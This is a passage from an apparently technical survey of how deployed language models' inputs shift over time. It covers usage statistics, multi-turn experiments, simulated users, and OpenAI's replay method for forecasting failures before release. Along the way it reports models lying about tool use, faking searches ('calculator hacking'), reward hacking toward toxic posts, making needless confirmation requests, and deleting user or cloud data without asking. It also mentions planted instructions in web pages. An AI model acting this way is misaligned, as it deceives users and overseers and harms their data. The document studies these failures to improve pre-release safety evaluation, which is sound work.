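Web pages are harder to assess because Chang and colleagues counted addresses but didn't record how many of the pages were written by AI. An estimate for the whole web wouldn't fill this gap, because agents fetch some pages far more often than others. If the agent fetched each address that didn't recur only once, their numbers imply that it fetched about 500 popular pages a total of 2,800 times and about 1,600 others once each. If AI systems wrote half of the less popular pages and none of the popular ones, they would have written 38 percent of the pages but only 18 percent of the copies that the agent read. If they instead wrote half of the popular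 pages and none of the others, the figures would be 12 and 32 percent. To learn how much AI-written text returns to models, someone would have to classify the fetched copies and repeat this as the web changes.

### Which descriptions stayed steady

Some variation in use is cyclical. Personal use rises from about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Such cycles can distort a short sample. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic attributes some of the drop to winter holidays. Separating seasonal changes from the trend would take several years of records, and the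 products have rarely stayed the same for that long.

Changes in how often messages fall into broad categories set a minimum for how much the inputs changed. A common measure of that change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. From July 2024 to July 2025, the probability that a ChatGPT message was a request for writing or technical help fell from 48 to about 29 percent, so the distance between the two distributions of messages was at least about 19 percentage points. Dividing the messages into finer categories could raise this minimum but not lower it.

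This minimum holds despite labelling errors, provided the same classifier labels both periods. Its errors can shrink a difference between two distributions, but only chance variation in the samples can make identical distributions look different. The rise in "expressing" conversations therefore probably reflects a real change in what people and models wrote, even if the label describes it badly.

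The inputs within a category can change even when the category's share stays the same. Practical guidance could have stayed at 29 percent while questions about symptoms replaced questions about homework. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella criticise the category for combining health questions with religious ones. When they grouped conversations without preset categories, the largest cluster in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2 percent of conversations. A global translation category would not show a rise in that cluster if there were an equal fall in another language pair.

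The list of tasks may be the most stable part of the records. Almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in earlier samples, although the ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 24 to 19 percent in three months. In terms of Musa's operational profiles, the list of operations was nearly complete, but their probabilities kept changing. However, Anthropic matches requests to a catalogue of human work that predates Claude. A new kind of request would probably be assigned to the nearest existing task, so part of this stability comes from the catalogue.

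The labels also describe short stretches of text. Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier at most ten earlier messages and cut each message at 5,000 characters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned OpenAI's topics from the first five exchanges of a conversation. If users began to behave differently after fifty turns, neither study's topic shares would be likely to show it, and the model has the most influence on its own input in long conversations.

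Some conversations are unavailable to anyone outside the company, and sometimes to anyone inside it. People may be especially likely to delete chats that were embarrassing or went wrong. Meng's formula implies that even a weak correlation between a conversation failing and its record being missing can make an estimate of a rare failure rate very inaccurate. The records in the table mostly measure use, not failure, so they don't show whether failure rates changed along with the categories. Researchers can test that more directly by replaying recorded conversations.

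A sample of usage records can miss uses that are rare but still matter for a one-in-a-million claim. At 2.6 billion messages a day, a kind of request that makes up a millionth of ChatGPT's traffic arrives about 2,600 times daily. The sample of 1.1 million would contain about one example on average, and there is a one-in-three chance it would contain none. If that kind of request became ten times as common halfway through the study, the second half of the sample would contain about five or six examples, probably grouped under a broad category such as "how-to advice".

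## Experiments on how a model changes its own later inputs

Experimenters can assign different models to people at random, which lets them separate the effects of a better model from those of users' habits in a way that usage records can't. They can also edit one part of a conversation and keep the rest fixed. They have studied how people react to a model's outputs, how keeping a model's replies in the conversation affects the model, and what happens when it rereads notes and other traces it left behind.

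### People with a better model write different prompts

The clearest experiment on users dates from December 2023 and used image generators rather than chatbots. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to reproduce a picture by writing text prompts. Each person had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic pay. The researchers randomly assigned people, without telling them, to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model, GPT-4, first rewrote each prompt. They analysed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people.

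People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer on average than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap grew over successive attempts. They also reused and refined their earlier prompts more often. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. Because participants were randomly assigned to a model, the difference in prompts can be attributed to the model. The image generators had no memory and processed each prompt separately, so their earlier outputs could affect their later inputs only through the person who had seen them.

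Jahani and colleagues then ran both groups' prompts on both models and scored how closely the images matched the target. The table shows the gain in this score compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People using DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| People using DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 (could be chance) | 0.0164 |

Running the old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about half of the total gain. The rest came from people adapting their prompts, and a company that tested DALL-E 3 only on its DALL-E 2 logs would have missed it. The estimate for adaptation, with a p-value of 0.024, is less certain than the estimate for the model change. The longer prompts barely improved DALL-E 2's results, so their benefit depended on the model.

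In performative prediction terms, the two sets of prompts are samples from two points on a distribution map. The group with automatic rewriting adds a third, where the image model's inputs changed although the image model stayed the same. GPT-4 often added details to the prompts or changed their meaning, and its rewriting removed 58 percent of the gain from DALL-E 3.

The experiment covers one upgrade and a single short session. It also fixed the task, so people could change how they asked but not what they asked for. Outside a laboratory, people may bring harder work to a better model, which this experiment couldn't detect. Jahani and colleagues leave text generation and programming to later research.

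Chat users can react to a model more directly, by referring to its last reply. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to sort users' messages in public chat logs. They found that 36.4 percent of the messages in multi-turn conversations could be answered without the earlier conversation. The model may still have affected those messages. For example, a user who moves on to an unrelated question after a good answer might have stayed to complain about a bad one.

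### Replies that stay in the conversation

A chat model's input also includes its own earlier replies. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user gives a task in pieces. They took 600 instructions from standard tests of coding, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into fragments. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and in later messages reveals how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user, choosing which fragment to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

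Scores were 39 percent lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. On database queries, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 46 percent. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when all the fragments arrived in one message. In a smaller experiment with two models, two fragments were enough to lower scores.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). In the piecemeal conversations, good runs scored 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Turning off most of the randomness in GPT-4o's outputs cut the gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model had the full instruction. In the piecemeal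 conversations, the gap was still about 30 points, even when the researchers also turned off most of the simulated user's randomness. Language models' outputs can still vary at that setting, and presumably one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues think that models guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own guesses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, rather than simply an unreliable model. The original experiment can't settle this, because giving instructions piecemeal changes both when the model receives information and how much of its own text it reads.

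Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of a model's earlier replies from the effect of the user's piecemeal messages. They recorded piecemeal conversations with five models, kept the user's messages unchanged, and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then rewrote the last reply. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

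This small average comes from many changes in both directions. Of the 1,924 conversations that the researchers could mark as a success or a failure, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose from 69 to 75 percent, but 26 percent of the outcomes changed. Some of these changes must be noise, since repeating the same edit didn't always give the same kind of result. Li and colleagues picked 60 edits of a single reply and ran each three times, and 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

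The effect also depended on the task. Removing earlier replies raised the score on tool calls by 0.223 and lowered it on coding by 0.133. The coding score may have dropped because a model can build on an earlier draft of a program. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length improved scores by almost exactly as much as replacing them with one word, so shorter text doesn't explain the improvement.

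Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and edited one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of them, at least one edit improved the result. This figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the bad result, because the researchers had selected conversations with bad results and tried about six edits on each, so some would have improved by chance.

Results from real chat logs are similar. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, another language model often judged the next reply to be as good or better. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the first method when it could see its old reply, but wrote correct code when it couldn't.

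### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's earlier text can include mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning. The model has a list in which each word stands for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers made up histories of earlier turns in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100.

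The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Making models larger didn't solve this. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors.

This matters for estimating a failure probability because, in real use, the model's own errors become part of its history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes an error on 1 step in 1,000 while its history is clean, and on 50 in 1,000 once there has been an error. A tester who always supplies clean histories will predict 0.1 errors per 100-step task, but the actual average is about 0.33 because each task continues from the model's earlier errors. About 90 percent of tasks have no errors under either the tester's prediction or real use, so the extra errors all fall in tasks that already contained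 one.

Newer models don't show this effect in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that the models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. The researchers also suggest that training a model on whether its answers are right, and not only on predicting the next text, may make it less likely to continue a pattern of errors.

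Reasoning didn't help in the piecemeal conversations of Laban and colleagues, where OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models. This is plausibly because a model can easily ignore a wrong total if it can start again from the words, whereas it can mistake a guess in an earlier reply for something the user asked for. Laban and colleagues found that the reasoning models' replies were a third longer than other models', and that longer replies tended to contain more guesses.

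In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison between complete and piecemeal instructions on five models, including GPT-4o to link the results to the older ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.193 lower with piecemeal instructions than with complete ones. The drop was 0.164 for xAI's newer Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna, whose drop was about 30 percent smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five models on complete instructions, so a high score there didn't guarantee a small drop.

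There is weaker evidence that errors also lead to further errors in agents' work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated how many of the failures looked like self-reinforcing error: about 20 percent on a test of general assistants, 33 percent in a simulated web shop and 48 percent on simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgements about runs that had already failed. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, without the first mistake causing the second.

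### Notes and other traces that the model rereads

An agent can also change something outside the conversation and read the result later. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied such loops in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one simulation, an agent tried to increase engagement on Twitter and could read its own earlier posts. Its posts became more engaging over successive rounds, but also more toxic. The researchers concluded that tests on fixed datasets are not enough for agents like this, because such tests leave out the feedback.

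Stored notes create a similar loop. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one bad entry can do damage for many steps. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that set its own tasks over several runs. The agent chose the most varied tasks when its instructions encouraged it to record what it had tried and the results. If it didn't store a user's feedback, the feedback soon stopped having any effect.

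An experimenter can test whether different models end up reading different things by starting them all from the same text. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six models three times each. Szeider told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's output from each cycle became part of its input to the next. The agent could also store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

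The agents soon began working on different things. In one run, OpenAI's o3 took up the subject of ant colonies, designed an algorithm based on them, and spent the tenth cycle looking for bugs in its own code. In all three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. Average messages to the operator ranged from 0.7 per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, so the models also differed in how much human text they added to their own inputs.

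Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, in which the model carried out projects, ran experiments on itself, or philosophised about itself. For three of the six models, all three runs followed the same pattern. Randomly assigning the same 18 labels to the runs would produce only about 0.5 such models on average, so the choice of model probably influenced the pattern. But the models also ran with different settings for randomness and output length, and three runs per model is very few.

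These agents also had no task. A coding agent has a request, a project and a set of tests that keep bringing it back to the same subject, so two models doing this work would probably drift apart less. How much less could depend on the length of the task, because an agent that maintains a project for months may read its own notes every day, while one that fixes a single bug has little chance to.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

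Laban and colleagues used a simulated user because experiments with people are slow and expensive, and many tests of agents also use one. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, so it assigns a probability to every message it could send. Together with the model under test and a set of tasks and tools, it exactly defines a distribution over trajectories. A tester can sample from that distribution before release, as often as the budget allows. But the user messages in those trajectories come from a simulator, and several groups have compared its behavior with that of people.

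These experiments mostly use τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a customer with an assigned goal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 user simulators. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations.

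The simulators made the agent's work easier by volunteering details early and rarely getting angry. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The figures for politeness alone imply a total variation distance of at least about 34 percentage points between the two distributions of messages. The simulator also produces far too few short messages, which can invalidate a claim about rare failures. Suppose an agent fails on one short message in 100,000 and never on longer ones. Given the share of short messages in each distribution, it would fail on 2.9 messages per million from people but only 0.1 per million from GPT-4o. A tester who sampled three million simulated messages would have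 a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case they would claim a failure rate below one in a million.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. With GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shopping tasks, the success rate ranged from 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each simulator produces its own distribution of inputs, and the test does not show which is closest to that of real customers.

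They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of these tasks, which they had sorted by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The simulator was too easy on some tasks but not on others. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people in the United States. Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the agent would fail some tasks five times in a row by chance. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people in the United States.

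The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. Among Americans, it was 50.6 percent with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. A single success rate for human users therefore depends on who takes part.

A simulator can also change which failures a tester sees. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people, compared with 40 percent of those with the simulator. The people had often misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them. A developer who relied on the simulator might spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

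Some simulators don't follow the role they are given. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks simulated customers in τ-bench tasks against their own instructions, and found violations in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations. Better instructions help only sometimes. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the errors for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to match their findings about people, some behaviours became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

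The people in these studies were also playing a part. Someone paid to return an imaginary order may be more patient than a customer who wants a refund, so a simulator that matches the participants may not match real users. Each study also paired people with a single agent, so the studies measure how far a simulator's messages are from people's, but not whether it would react to a change of model as people do. A company needs to predict that reaction to forecast a new model's inputs. In the image experiment, people's reaction to the change of model accounted for about half of the improvement.

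### Changed inputs and changed performance

Jahani and colleagues found that people using different models wrote different prompts, which shows that a model can change $D(x)$, the probability of each input, through its users. Szeider's experiments with agents suggest, on a much smaller scale, that a model can also change $D(x)$ through stored notes. The comparisons of real and simulated customers show that $D(x)$ changes when the users change and the agent stays the same.

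Li, Huang and Sinha and their colleagues edited the conversation histories, so their results concern $f(x)$, the chance of failure on a given input. They show that models do better or worse depending on which earlier replies they read. The results that Jahani and colleagues got by rerunning prompts on a second model also concern $f(x)$. Laban and colleagues decided that information would arrive in fragments, but their simulated user chose each fragment in response to the model, and their scores don't separate these two influences.

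To measure both effects together for a chat or coding model, researchers would have to randomly assign real users to one of two models, record what they write, and then run each group's conversations on the other model. The failures in all these experiments are also common enough to appear in a few hundred conversations. A change in the inputs that barely affects how often those failures occur could still multiply the rate of a one-in-a-million failure.

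## Replaying real conversations to forecast the next deployment

A company about to replace one model with another can take recent conversations with the old model, have the new model write one reply in each, and count the failures. This is simpler than reweighting its logs or simulating its users. If past inputs resemble future ones closely enough, the count will forecast the failure rate after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, on models that OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. Three of these researchers had published an earlier version in December 2025 under the name production evaluations, and the 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of its misalignment categories.

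### One new reply in an old conversation

The researchers pick user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. They keep only the conversation up to and including each message (the prefix), and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt for each category) labels every reply. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

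Let $D_Y(h)$ be the probability of input $h$ while the old model $Y$ is in use, $D_X(h)$ the same for the new model $X$, and $f_X(h)$ the chance that $X$ fails on $h$. The forecast and the rate after release are then

$$r(X\to Y)=\sum_h D_Y(h)\,f_X(h),\qquad r(X)=\sum_h D_X(h)\,f_X(h)$$

The new model writes the graded reply in both cases, so both sums contain the same $f_X$. If the test setup is faithful and the samples are large, the forecast can be wrong only because $D_Y$ differs from $D_X$. Replay also needs no importance weights, because it leaves the old model's replies in the prefix without estimating how likely the new model was to write them.

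In the README task, for example, a tester could replay the fifth input, where the user complains about a missing component. The prefix would contain the old model's incomplete diagram, and the new model would have to fix it. If the new model draws better diagrams, the old logs will contain more complaints like this one, and fewer requests to extend a finished diagram, than the new deployment will produce.

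Williams and colleagues describe their method as a single-turn approximation that may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

Some failures become visible only when the user responds, so regenerating one reply isn't enough to find them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The user ran it and complained of losing all their data. Sheahan notes that the failure would have been hard to detect without that complaint. In another conversation, the model ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, over eight consecutive turns. A grader that labels only the last reply could easily pass each of these offers.

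### Which conversations the study used

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing search results.

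The test used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. Since the same exclusions applied before and after release, the test is fair for this part of ChatGPT, but it gives no direct evidence about the rest of OpenAI's traffic.

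The missing API traffic comes from products that other companies build with their own system prompts and tools, such as customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before customers use them. Nubank simulates conversations in batches of 100, and any tool that reads or changes stored data returns synthetic responses. These tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to choose which changes to try on customers and doesn't expect them to reproduce real use, so the results can't fill the gap in OpenAI's study.

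### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies in eight of the 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
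| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools, shown in the first row. This behavior became three times as common, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly, using conversations in which a different model had answered. The method did worst on calculator hacking, shown in the last row, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

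Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Fabricated facts were more than 50 times as common as self-harm failures with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so any forecast that gets the order of the categories roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, the replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88. Assuming, without running any test, that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same gives a correlation of about 0.87.

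Predicting which failures will become more common is harder. Here the researchers compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. Across nine categories of harmful content and three changes of model, they found 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed were in the extremism category, where neither model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no direction. Without those three cases, replay would be right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. Replay's advantage is partly that it doesn't need a special set of prompts hard enough to reveal a difference between two good models.

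Replay did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by the probability it gave to the outcome. With $K$ failures in $N$ replies, the score is

$$-\frac{K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value for an overall advantage was 0.66, so there was no sign of one. Common failures have the most influence on this average. The gain from predicting the rise in lying about tools was almost exactly cancelled by the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then tipped the balance.

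Replay predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A company most needs to know about the categories that changed this much, but it learns which ones they are only after release. Selecting them also favours replay, because they are the categories where "no change" was a bad forecast.

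### Which forecasts were blind

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. After the release they made their simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had made replay look better by comparison. One had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the p-values for replay's advantage at each stage.

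| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

They report only the corrected analysis as their result, and state that the p-value of 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to assign signs to the differences between the two methods, and the p-value is 0.047 because 24 of them give an average at least as favourable to replay. One more poor forecast could have raised it above 0.05.

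The team's audit of replayed conversations for unfamiliar failures has had one success. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. Because the check was retrospective and the failure was fairly common, this is limited evidence that the audit would find others. For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in a sample of 700,000 replies, and the researchers predicted that none would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten is about half a percent. The prediction therefore assumes that the audit never misses a failure with ten or more examples.

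### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the prefixes are old or because the test setup differs from the real service. The setup includes the software that runs the model, the web pages that a search returns and the state of any files the model can change. Williams and colleagues separated the two sources by adding a third measurement. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they replayed its own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives three rates for each category:

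1. $r(5.4\to5.2)$, the forecast, in which GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes in the test setup.
2. $r(5.4\to5.4)$, in which GPT-5.4 replies to its own prefixes in the test setup.
3. $r(5.4)$, the rate in real use.

Between the first rate and the second, only the prefixes change. Between the second and the third, only the setup changes. The total error is the product of these two changes:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}\times\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}$$

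The two factors can cancel. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 10. The old prefixes halved the estimate and the unrealistic setup doubled it, so the forecast is right by luck.

The largest errors came mostly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the setup must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT used to run the model, and they have since fixed this.

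None of the 20 average failure rates changed by more than a factor of about 2.5 between GPT-5.2's prefixes and GPT-5.4's own. This is the study's most important number for whether inputs have a stable distribution, because the comparison includes the model's effects on its inputs as well as everything else that changed in between. GPT-5.4's prefixes contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, whereas GPT-5.2's prefixes contain another model's replies and the reactions to those. One set comes from December and January, and the other from March.

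But the researchers collected the GPT-5.4 conversations between one and three weeks after release, so people who take months to discover what a new model can do would hardly have begun to change their habits. GPT-5.4 was also the next version of the same product. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

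OpenAI has since made replay a regular part of its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI first replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, to measure the error from the setup alone. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. OpenAI then compared the two models within the simulation, so that any bias affecting both would cancel. It couldn't fairly retest its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because its improvements had changed the simulation too much.

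### Changes while one model is in use

Williams and colleagues found that weekly failure rates changed during a single model's deployment, although they would stay constant if each model had its own fixed deployment distribution, as a distribution map assumes. For the models before GPT-5.4, the rate in the median category varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Changing the model made the bigger difference only in the quarter of categories with the most variation.

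The paper warns that OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation came from users. The input distribution still wasn't constant, because the system prompt is part of every input.

Some of the variation is probably also chance. The GPT-5.2 sample covers a little over seven weeks, or about 27,000 conversations a week if they were spread evenly. At that volume, a failure with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, but might easily appear three times one week and not at all the next. Chance matters much less for common failures such as fabricated facts.

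The researchers drew the prefixes for their forecasts from a long period, which covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal effects. Judging by the weekly rates, the most recent conversations would probably have worked better. A company that uses only recent conversations gets prefixes closer to future use, but has fewer of them for estimating uncommon failures.

### Replaying an agent's work

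Agents are harder to replay because an agent's next input depends on what its tools return. If a new model asks to open a file that the old model never opened, the log doesn't contain the result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, using only tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code.

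With no further help, the simulated responses were easy to spot. A judge, which was GPT-5.4, saw the real continuation of a task and the simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that a repeated tool call gets the same result;
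- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which commands can actually run;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other tasks;
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything.

With all four, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the failure rates were also similar to those in the real record.

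The 49.5 percent is good evidence that the typical tool response looked right, but it can't rule out rare differences that matter. Suppose one real task in a thousand includes a web page with a planted instruction, the simulator never writes such a page, and everything else is identical. Even a perfect judge could tell real from simulated in only one pair in a thousand, so the simulated continuation would still win 49.95 percent of the time. An agent that fails only on planted instructions would never fail in the simulation.

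The original record also helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one. In the README task, a replay works best if the new model fetches the same web page as the old one. If it runs a different search, the simulator has to predict the contents of a page that isn't in the record.

Results for newer agents are further from 50 percent. The simulated continuation won 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in both cases, and it may simply be better at spotting simulated continuations than GPT-5.4 was. OpenAI also partially checked the GPT-5.6 Sol forecast against real use. The replay predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used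 the model.

### Models that notice the replay

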